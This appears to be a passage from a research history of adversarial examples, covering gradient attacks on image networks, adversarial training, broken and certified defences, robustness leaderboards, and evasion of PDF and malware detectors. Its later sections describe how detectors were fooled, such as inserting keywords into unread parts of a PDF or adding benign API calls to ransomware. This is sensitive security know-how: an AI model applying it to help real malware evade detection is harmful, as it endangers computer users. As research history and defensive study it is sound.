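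The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work with first showing that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable, contrary to the NDSS result. Because the work tested a different detector, it refuted the NDSS paper's explanation more than its measurement. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

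### A by-product of interpreting networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a question about interpretation. Researchers had been looking for the meaning of a single unit in a network by collecting the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units produced collections that looked just as meaningful. They then turned to the common assumption that a network which classifies an image correctly will also classify nearly identical images correctly. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

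minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f(x) is the network's label for x, and ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. A label jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem, which replaces the label with the loss:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels.

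The loss is small when the network confidently assigns the label l. A larger c gives more weight to keeping the change small and less to getting the label l. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as a search for the value of c that gives the closest image with the wrong label. For each value, L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimization method, finds the change.

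The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. They altered a set of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of a pixel's 255 steps. On MNIST's handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

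Szegedy and colleagues found this puzzling, since the networks did very well on new images. They suggested that the misclassified images might lie in tiny pockets, spread like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one is always close by but a random sample never hits one. They also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change in its input. The product of these limits, ignoring the normalisation steps between layers, is about 790,000. Because this is only an upper limit, it is consistent with the failures but doesn't prove that they exist.

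Szegedy's paper does not describe an attacker and cites none of the earlier work on spam filters or malware. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, coined the name "adversarial examples" while helping to write it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes the two discoveries as concurrent. Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 and Szegedy's appeared online that December, but Goodfellow's first written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012.

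### Minimum distance and maximum confidence

The two optimization problems swap the objective and the constraint.

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | The score for "malicious", g(x) | The size of the change, ‖r‖₂ |
| Required | The change is at most d_max | The label becomes l |
| Measure of change | Depends on the application: keywords added for PDFs | Euclidean distance between images |
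| Other limits | PDF keyword counts can only rise | Pixels stay between 0 and 1 |
| Result | The most confident mistake within a limit | The nearest mistake |

Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 2.0, and each added keyword lowers the score by 0.5. The smallest change that evades the detector is five keywords, which bring the score to −0.5. An attacker who can add ten keywords and wants the detector to misclassify the file as confidently as possible can bring the score to −3.0. If the vendor then tightens the detector to flag everything above −1, it catches the version with five added keywords but not the one with ten. Biggio and colleagues gave this as their reason for not stopping at the decision boundary. The extra margin also helps an attacker who has only a rough copy of the detector.

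Finding the smallest change that causes a mistake is the better way to study a model. It gives a distance for each input without a preset limit, and it shows how sharply the model's decisions can change around an ordinary image. Evaluating how well a detector will hold up requires the error rate at each level of attacker effort, and Biggio and Roli argue that this calls for maximum-confidence attacks. In their view, minimum distances support only statements about the average change needed to cause a mistake.

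That criticism applies mainly to how researchers report the distances. An attack can fool the model within a limit exactly when the input's nearest mistake lies within that limit, so a full list of nearest distances also gives the error rate at every limit, but an average does not. If the average distance is 0.06, every image might have its nearest mistake at 0.06, and no attack with a limit of 0.05 would succeed. Or half the images might have one at 0.01 and half at 0.11, and an attack with that limit could fool the model on half of them. Both methods also depend on the search. Gradient descent can get stuck, so a failed search doesn't show that no mistake exists.

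### Transfer to a second model

Both papers found that inputs built against one model can fool another, but they tested this for different reasons. Biggio and colleagues wanted to know how well an attacker could do without knowing the detector's learned parameters. Their attacker knew the features and the type of model, collected 100 files, labeled them by querying the real detector, and used them to train a copy, always of the same model type. Attacks computed on the copy worked almost as well on the real detector, which was trained on five times as many files.

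Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the mistakes were specific to one training run by trying networks with different numbers of layers and units, and networks trained on entirely separate data. In one test, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained a network of the same design on each. Images altered so that the first network misclassified all of them caused a 5.9% error rate on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size gave 2.7%. Enlarged changes made to fool the second network caused a 27% error rate on the first.

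The smallest change that fools a model moves an image just across that model's boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary will often still classify it correctly. Images pushed further past the boundary fool other models much more often, which makes them better suited to an attacker who has only an imperfect copy of the target.

### The linear explanation and a one-step attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which appeared at ICLR in 2015, attributed adversarial examples to the way networks add up their inputs and rejected the idea that they lie in scattered pockets. A linear model with weights w gives the input x the score w·x. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore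 grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers. If a linear model's weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can move the model's score by 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this is enough to turn 95% confidence in the right class into 95% confidence in the wrong one. Changes in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015.

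Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that researchers design them to behave in fairly linear ways because this makes them easier to train. If so, an attacker can treat the network as linear near a given image and compute the whole change in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with the correct label y, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, takes only the sign of each number in the gradient and moves the corresponding pixel by ε in that direction.

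For example, suppose a linear model has weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, and a four-pixel image of the positive class has values 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The image's score s is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.9, and its loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), is 0.34.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Gradient of the loss | New value, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.58 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1 | +0.29 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.87 | 0.4 |
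| 4 | 0.7 | −2 | +0.58 | 0.8 |

The new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.6 = 0.1, and the loss rises to 0.64. The model is still barely right because the attacker can add up the effects of changing only four pixels.

The method fixes a limit and looks for the worst result within it, so it has the form of Biggio's problem rather than Szegedy's, although the paper cites only Szegedy's. The meaning of the limit changed, though. Biggio's d_max represented how much the attacker could change the input, while Goodfellow and colleagues justified ε by the precision of a camera or an image file, since a sensible classifier should ignore differences that the file can't record. In practice they used much larger values, such as 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the range from black to white. They argued that people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

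At that setting, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated as it learns. Half of the loss came from ordinary images and half from versions altered to fool the network in its current state.

| Test on MNIST | Error without adversarial training | Error with adversarial training |
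|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, original network | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| Ordinary digits, larger network | 1.14% | 0.78% |
| Digits altered to fool the network itself | 89.4% | 17.9% |
| Digits altered to fool the other network | 40.9% | 19.6% |

Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86% to 90% on altered digits, so the direction of the changes mattered. The improvement on ordinary digits was small but real in these runs, and might appeal even to practitioners who aren't concerned about attackers. The 17.9% error rate is probably too favourable, because it comes from the same one-step attack used in training, and a longer search might find more mistakes. When the trained network made mistakes, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

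The linear account also offers an explanation for transfer. If different models learn similar weights from similar data, a change that lines up with one model's weights will line up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by showing a simple linear classifier the digits that had fooled the maxout network. When the linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is confident only near points it has learned, did so 54.3% of the time. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of digits altered to fool it, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, a much weaker form of resistance than Šrndić and Laskov had reported for their RBF detector.

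Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the linearity argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, calling its formal reasoning unconvincing. They found that some linear classifiers aren't vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that those which are fail on different kinds of images from deep networks. The fast gradient sign method works on many networks whether or not linearity is the main cause of their vulnerability.

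### Why the image version drew the crowd

Nobody seems to have tested why the image papers attracted so many more researchers than the malware paper, and most of the evidence is what participants said later. In the malware paper, Biggio and colleagues had already used gradients against neural networks, altered MNIST digits, shown that attacks transfer between models and published at a machine learning conference, so none of these can explain the difference alone. Unlike the researchers behind the image papers, they did not use photographs, attack leading networks or make changes that people couldn't see.

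Surprise is the best-supported explanation for the interest. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) says that the contradiction between the networks' answers and what people see set off wide interest. Biggio and Roli, who had reason to want the credit to go elsewhere, also point to changes almost invisible to the human eye. These are recollections, but they come from both sides. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a blog post from March 2015, suggests more simply that the focus was on images because they are fun to look at. It also shows that linear classifiers have the same flaw.

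The rise of deep learning probably mattered too. Goodfellow argues that until about 2013, when machine learning systems began to match people on some benchmarks, they made so many ordinary mistakes that one more was of little interest. This is plausible, but it's one participant's view. More people were also working on deep networks each year, which would have increased the number of papers on almost any question about them.

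Experiments became easier to run. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the computation L-BFGS required had made it hard to experiment extensively with adversarial training, and their own method needs only one gradient per image. Testing also needed no new human labels, because researchers can assume that an altered image keeps its original class if ε is small enough. Goodfellow later described this as a way to avoid slow and expensive labelling by people. It is unclear whether easier experiments brought people into the field or just let those already there do more.

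Public data is a weaker explanation. Anyone could download MNIST or ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while Šrndić and Laskov had to gather 595 gigabytes of PDFs. But Biggio and colleagues also used MNIST, and they took their malicious PDFs from Contagio, a collection on a public blog, so a newcomer could have repeated their work without a security company's help.

The dates are consistent with open preprints having helped the deep learning papers spread. The Szegedy paper was on the preprint server arXiv in December 2013, before it appeared at ICLR, and the Goodfellow paper followed a year later. The Biggio paper did not appear there until August 2017, and by July 2018 Carlini (2018) listed it among the first papers that a newcomer to adversarial examples should read. With only one paper on the security side, though, we can't separate the effect of the preprint from that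 of the photographs. The Szegedy paper's reputation has lasted. In 2024, ICLR (2024) gave its first test-of-time award, for papers from its 2013 and 2014 conferences, and the Szegedy paper came second, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*.

Another reason Goodfellow gives concerns the years after 2015. The game of changing an image within a fixed limit is simple to state, but defenders found it extremely hard to win.

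## 2016–2018: worst-case robustness becomes the standard problem

Between 2016 and 2018, most researchers on adversarial examples settled on one problem, training a network that stays correct however an attacker changes each input within a fixed limit. The version they adopted appeared at ICLR in 2018. But several of the papers that led to it appeared at security conferences, so the shift to this problem didn't coincide with the move to deep learning conferences.

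### Image attacks at security conferences

Papers on attacking deep networks reached the security venues in 2016. One was *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), presented at EuroS&P, the European counterpart of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Papernot and colleagues began as security researchers usually do, with a list of possible attackers. They ranked attackers by aim, from lowering a network's confidence to making it assign a particular input to a particular wrong class, and by resources. The strongest attacker has the network's weights and training data, and the weakest has only a collection of inputs and outputs. They left out anyone who tampers with training.

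"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" (2016) presents an attack that requires a network's weights but not its training data. For each pixel of an MNIST digit, the attacker computes how raising it would change each of the network's ten outputs, one per digit. The attacker then finds the pair of pixels that does most to raise the output for the desired wrong digit while lowering the total of the others, turns both to full intensity, and repeats. This produced the desired label 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of 784. Participants recruited online correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of digits in which the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels.

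Papernot and colleagues took their list of attackers from computer security but defined a successful attack in terms of images. A change was acceptable if people still saw the same digit, and its size was the number of altered pixels. They expected that changing few features would also help attackers evade malware detectors, whose input files are harder to alter than pictures, but they experimented only on digits.

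The same group then proposed a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which appeared at the IEEE Symposium in 2016. Defensive distillation adapts a method for copying one network's knowledge into another. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns one raw score per class into probabilities. The trainer divides the scores by a constant T before this step, trains a first network on the usual labels, and then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities. T is set back to 1 when the second network is used. The defence cut the success rate of the pixel-pair attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

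Defensive distillation hid the gradient but left the network's mistakes in place. The method divides the network's raw scores by a temperature T during training, then sets T back to 1. If T is 20, the network has to learn raw scores about 20 times as large as usual to label an image confidently. A gap of 5 between two classes during training becomes a gap of 100 when T returns to 1, so the wrong class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and the gradient is practically zero. Biggio and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 2013, when their search stalled on very confident neural networks. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the scores again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to a standard attack. They got the label they wanted on 96.4% of the images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

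Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, appeared at the IEEE Symposium in 2017. It introduced three attacks, one minimising the number of altered pixels, another the Euclidean length of the change, and the third the largest change to any pixel. Against distilled networks, all three succeeded on every image tested. Images built to fool an ordinary network with high confidence also fooled the distilled one, so attacking it directly wasn't necessary. Carlini and Wagner asked designers of new defences to test them against at least these attacks first, and hoped the attacks would become a benchmark.

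Carlini and Wagner assumed an attacker with complete access to the network. They took three norms from earlier image papers, made no claim about which best matches what people notice, and left the search for a better measure to others. They wrote that an attacker who can slightly alter malware so that it passes as harmless has defeated the detector entirely, but they ran their experiments on three image collections. One of the four main security conferences had now published both an influential attack and the defence it broke, and both papers limited the attacker only by a norm. At least in these three papers, the problem had begun to change within computer security.

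### Training against the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest between attacker and trainer as a single formula. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. In their version, which appeared at ICLR in 2018, an attacker may change each input first:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

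In the formula, the attacker takes an image x with correct label y and picks the change δ, from a set S of allowed changes, that makes the loss L as large as possible. E is the average over D, the source of the images and their labels. The trainer picks the weights that make this average of worst losses as small as possible. For CIFAR-10, S contained every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, so ε was 8/255. Mądry and colleagues traced problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them around 1940.

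The inner problem, the maximum, is an attack on a fixed network. Mądry and colleagues solved it approximately by projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in S and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Each step is a fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size α, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to its nearest edge. Suppose a colour value is 100 and the attacker can move it between 92 and 108. The search might start at 103 and take steps of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which Π cuts to 108. If changes to other pixels reverse the gradient's sign, the value comes down again. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors had also followed the gradient in small steps and moved back whenever a step went too far. Biggio and Roli list such attacks among the things that deep learning researchers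 rediscovered.

The loss has many peaks within S, and the search may not reach the highest one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in very different places but at nearly the same loss, and none found a much higher peak. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this focus on gradient-based attacks to cryptography, which considers only attackers with realistic computing power. Their evidence was that one search method had failed to find a much higher peak, and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

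For the outer problem, the trainer finds the worst δ, holds it fixed, and computes the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x + δ. Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, but Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, allows the trainer to ignore this. Because δ is already the attacker's best choice, readjusting it slightly would barely increase the loss.

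The four-pixel image used earlier for the fast gradient sign method can illustrate one round of adversarial training. The weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2, and ε is 0.1. Because the model is linear, a single step finds the exact worst case, which moves the pixels to 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises the loss to 0.64. The outer step then trains on those attacked values as if they were the real image. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become about 2.24, −0.76, 3.19 and −1.62. The worst attack within ε can now lower the score only to 0.72, for a loss of 0.40. Adversarial training repeats this over many images and many rounds.

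The theorem's conditions don't quite hold for real networks, because their loss has kinks and the search finds only an approximate maximum. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The strength of the attack used in training and the size of the network also mattered. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to PGD, which supports the suspicion that the 17.9% error reported by Goodfellow and colleagues was too favourable. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned only to put every image in the same class, although they could learn the ordinary task.

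A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on seven-step attacks and tested it against several kinds of attack.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
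| 7 steps of PGD | 50.0% |
| 20 steps of PGD | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, computed on a second network trained the same way | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training only | 86.0% |

The robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8%. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, about eight points more than the robust network. On MNIST, with ε set to 0.3 of the range from black to white, the robust network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory but thought that secure networks were within reach. They published both networks and challenged others to attack them.

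### Proofs and broken defences

Surviving a strong attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, so other researchers looked for proofs. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), presented at ICLR, gave a certificate for a network with one hidden layer. It guaranteed that no attack changing each MNIST pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error above 35%. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), which appeared at ICML in 2018, handled deeper networks. Each hidden unit in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the set of outputs an attacker can reach has a complicated shape. Wong and Kolter replaced each unit with a looser one that allows a range of outputs. For example, if the attacker can put a unit's input anywhere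 between −1 and 3, an input of 0 can give any output from 0 to 0.75, instead of only 0. The reachable outputs then form a larger and simpler region, and if the network chooses the right label everywhere in it, no allowed attack can succeed. They bounded the worst point of the region with a slightly modified version of the usual gradient calculation, and trained the network on that bound. On MNIST, they proved that the error couldn't exceed 5.82% at ε = 0.1. The error under a PGD attack was 4.11%, so the bound was fairly tight. The error on unaltered digits was 1.80%, against 1.07% with ordinary training. Training took five hours, with 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation, and the method couldn't handle images of ImageNet size. Wong and Kolter also wanted researchers to study attacks that no norm describes, such as specially made glasses that defeat face recognition.

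At the same conference, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine unproven defences that ICLR had accepted for 2018, all of which were claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, much as distillation had. Some of these first clean up the image with a function that has no useful gradient, for example by rounding each pixel to one of a few shades. The attacker runs the cleaning step as normal but ignores it when computing the gradient, which is nearly right because the cleaned image looks much like the original. Against defences that alter the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The attacks stayed within the limits that each defence's designers had set. Six of the seven defences, used on their own, kept between 0% and 9% accuracy,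 and the seventh kept 55% on MNIST. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and the Mądry network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. That result probably did as much as the theory to make adversarial training the standard defence.

### What each symbol leaves out

The formula is short partly because each symbol fixes a choice that spam and malware researchers had made separately for each application.

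θ stands for the weights, which are the only thing the defender controls. A mail provider can also check the sender's address, pass doubtful messages to a person, or limit how many messages a new account can receive. The formula has no place for any of these, or for the harm that follows a mistake. The attacker, meanwhile, knows θ, because the inner search uses the network's gradient. The number of queries therefore doesn't matter, and the quarter of a million test messages in Lowd and Meek's experiment would be unnecessary. Assuming a fully informed attacker is sensible for anyone who wants a guarantee, since a network that withstands that attacker also withstands the others. It is less useful when the network falls short, as all of them do. Against the same seven-step attack, the Mądry network's accuracy was 50.0%, 64.2% or 86.0%, depending on what the attacker had to work with.

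The images and labels come from a distribution D that the attacker can't change, so the problem excludes poisoning by definition. Averaging over D also gives every image the same weight and doesn't let the attacker choose a starting image, as someone with a motive would. Suppose a filter has a robust accuracy of 45.8% and a criminal needs to get only one of ten versions of a forbidden picture through. If the filter's failures were independent, it would stop all ten only 0.04% of the time.

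The correct label y is the same before and after the attack, on the assumption that no allowed change alters what the picture shows.

S is the formula's only description of which changes the attacker can make and how hard they are. It treats every change inside S as equally easy and every change outside it as impossible, whereas in the 2004 spam game each altered word reduced the attacker's payoff. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can freely move a colour value by 8 steps but can't move it by 9, however much there is to gain. The usual S also allows every number to change independently in either direction, which is realistic for a digital image but not for PDF keyword counts or a working program. The mathematics doesn't require such an S. Mądry and colleagues define it as whatever captures the attacker's power, and they wanted better notions of similarity between images. S could in principle consist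 of working programs, but PGD is fast because moving a point back into a box is easy, and nobody has a comparably quick way to find the nearest working program.

Maximising L means that the attacker wants the largest possible loss, whichever wrong answer produces it. Mistaking a truck for a ship counts as much as mistaking it for a cat. In spam filtering, an unweighted loss would also drop the heavier penalty that Dalvi and colleagues put on losing legitimate messages.

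Biggio and Roli start from the attacker. Their model asks for the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and only then for a strategy, which they write as

maximise A(D′, K) over all D′ in Φ(D_c).

D_c is the set of samples the attacker starts with, Φ(D_c) is the set of all versions of those samples that the application permits, K is what the attacker knows (also written as θ), and A measures how well the altered samples D′ serve the attacker's goal. Anyone evaluating a real system has to specify all of these.

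| | Biggio and Roli | The min-max problem as used on images |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Evade the system, make it unusable or extract private information; affect chosen inputs or any; cause one particular error or any | Any wrong label, averaged over all images |
| Knowledge | Training data, features, learning algorithm and weights, each known exactly or only roughly | Everything about the network |
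| Capability | Alter inputs only, or training data as well, within the application's constraints | Alter each colour value by at most ε, after training |
| Strategy | Maximise whatever serves the goal | Maximise the loss on each image |
| Defender | Not part of the attacker model | Chooses the weights |

The difference affects, for example, what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker can have no knowledge at all. An attacker who hides malware by adding code that never runs has to know that the detector reads files, because the added code has no effect on a detector that watches programs run. The question hardly comes up with images, because everybody knows that the features are the pixels.

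The older scheme describes an attacker in much more detail than the min-max problem, which is one case of it with most of the attacker's properties already fixed. The older scheme sets out how to attack a system thoroughly, but it has no counterpart to the outer minimum. That minimum makes the min-max formula a training method as well, because the same calculation that attacks the network is used to improve it.

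### A score that anyone can reproduce

Security evaluations that make different assumptions about the attacker are hard to compare. One might report how many keywords it takes to evade a PDF detector, and another how many test messages it takes to learn a spam filter's weights. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, by contrast, is a single percentage on a public data set. Deep learning researchers already measured progress on ordinary image recognition this way, so the new score needed little explanation. Reviewers don't have to know how malware authors work, and theorists can study the formula as an optimisation problem. The ICLR and NeurIPS reviewing criteria don't mention an attacker, so a paper isn't penalised for leaving one out. This is an inference from how the conferences work, but it fits how quickly the problem spread there.

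The nine ICLR defences had shown that a robustness score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, so researchers standardised the attack too. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn and has no settings that a defence's designer could get wrong. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies it to every entry. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls RobustBench the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness and AutoAttack its standard tool. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for ε = 8/255 has 98 defended networks, with 48 attributed to papers at ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML and none to a security conference.

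Fixing ε makes networks easier to compare but hides how their accuracy changes at other values. Two networks could both have 60% accuracy at 8/255, while at 10/255 one keeps 50% and the other falls to 5%. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength for this reason, and Mądry and colleagues did so, but leaderboards rank networks by accuracy at a single ε.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

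The Mądry network now ranks 79th on the RobustBench list. The table shows the highest robust accuracy among the listed networks for each year in which a new record was set. Each network's robust accuracy is its lowest accuracy under any attack known to RobustBench.

| Year of the record | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
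| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry's defence, reported at 45.8% accuracy on attacked images, loses less than two points under AutoAttack, while most defences from the same period lose far more. Some later defences did no better than the seven that Athalye and colleagues defeated. One network tested with AutoAttack, from an ICLR 2020 paper, has 0.26% accuracy on attacked images.

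Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Much of the progress until then came from larger networks and more data. They trained their network on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. With a ten-step attack, each round of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked this network first in June 2026. The newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024, so there may be a better network that nobody has submitted.

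Results from a standard attack still need checking. A modified version of the same network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel (2026) ranks it as the most robust of all in *VanillaBench*. An attack adapted to the modification lowered its score to 73.10%, which would put it second. The adapted attack used a technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, which replaces a step that has no useful gradient with an approximation.

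Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered images. The 98 networks average 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images. Their accuracy on unaltered images is 7.59 points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary network. The ten most robust networks average 93.65% on unaltered images, which is still 5.85 points below the best ordinary network. Someone running an image classifier would have this lower accuracy on unaltered images even if attacks were rare.

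Proofs remain far behind. One network on the list is identified as verifiably robust. Its proved accuracy at this ε is 32.24%, and it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Wong and Kolter's much better figures were for handwritten digits, an easier task.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far the score could rise. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic data sets of different sizes and quality, fitted a curve to the results, and found that robust accuracy should level off at about 90%, however much computation goes into training. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. In a small test, they also showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. People classified only about 90% of these correctly, because the rest no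 longer looked like what their labels said. One image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to them, although no colour value had changed by more than 8 steps in 255. The benchmark would still count any answer other than "horse" as wrong.

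## Since 2014: attacks that must work as real files, and what they cost

A photograph is still a valid image however much it is altered, but an altered program may not run. Researchers who attacked malware detectors therefore had to fool the model with a file that still worked as intended. Four of the best-known studies of this problem appeared at the main security conferences between 2014 and 2020, while the fixed perturbation budget was becoming standard for images.

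### A lower score and a broken program

Suppose a detector checks which system functions a Windows program calls, adds up a weight for each, and flags any program whose total exceeds 1.5. A ransomware program, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, calls a function that encrypts data (weight 1.4) and one that writes to a file (1.1). Its total is 2.5, so the detector flags it. The attack that changes the fewest features removes the encryption call, which lowers the total to 1.1. The detector no longer flags the program. But the program's next step needs the encrypted data, so it crashes and the victim has no reason to pay.

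The attacker could instead add calls that play a sound and open a print window, each with a weight of −0.6. The total drops to 1.3 and the ransomware still works. This attack changes twice as many features as the one that doesn't work.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that swapping the Windows function WriteFile for ReadFile changes what a program does, and that changing an arbitrary byte can produce an invalid instruction that crashes it. It is also unclear which changes count as small. For example, WriteFile could be considered closer to ReadFile, which works on the same kind of object, or to RegSetValueEx, which also writes, but to the Windows settings database. They observe that most published attacks, even at security conferences, concern images. One reason they give is that a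 complete attack on a real file is harder to carry out.

### An attack on a live PDF detector

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov presented *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* at the IEEE Symposium. Biggio and Roli credit its attack with showing that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. The attack targeted PDFrate, a public website that scored any PDF a visitor uploaded. Its model was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". The trees used 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. PDFrate's designers had published descriptions of 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt those 135 and found a way to change 68, although they could increase but not decrease 33 of those.

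Their method used a difference between PDFrate and PDF readers. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where a short trailer gives the position of an index of the file's contents, and jumps to that index. PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end for keywords. Text inserted between the index and the trailer therefore changes PDFrate's features but doesn't affect the reader. If a file contains the keyword "obj" five times, inserting "obj obj" there raises PDFrate's count to seven and leaves the malicious part of the file unchanged.

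The attackers couldn't set the features to whatever they liked. For one file, the 2013 gradient attack chose some values that no file can have.

| Feature | Original file | Value the attack chose | Value in the finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Length of author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |

The name has 11 characters because four other features count its lowercase letters, capitals, digits and remaining characters, and the attack chose values for them that add up to 11. Šrndić and Laskov translated the features one at a time and hoped the finished file would be close enough.

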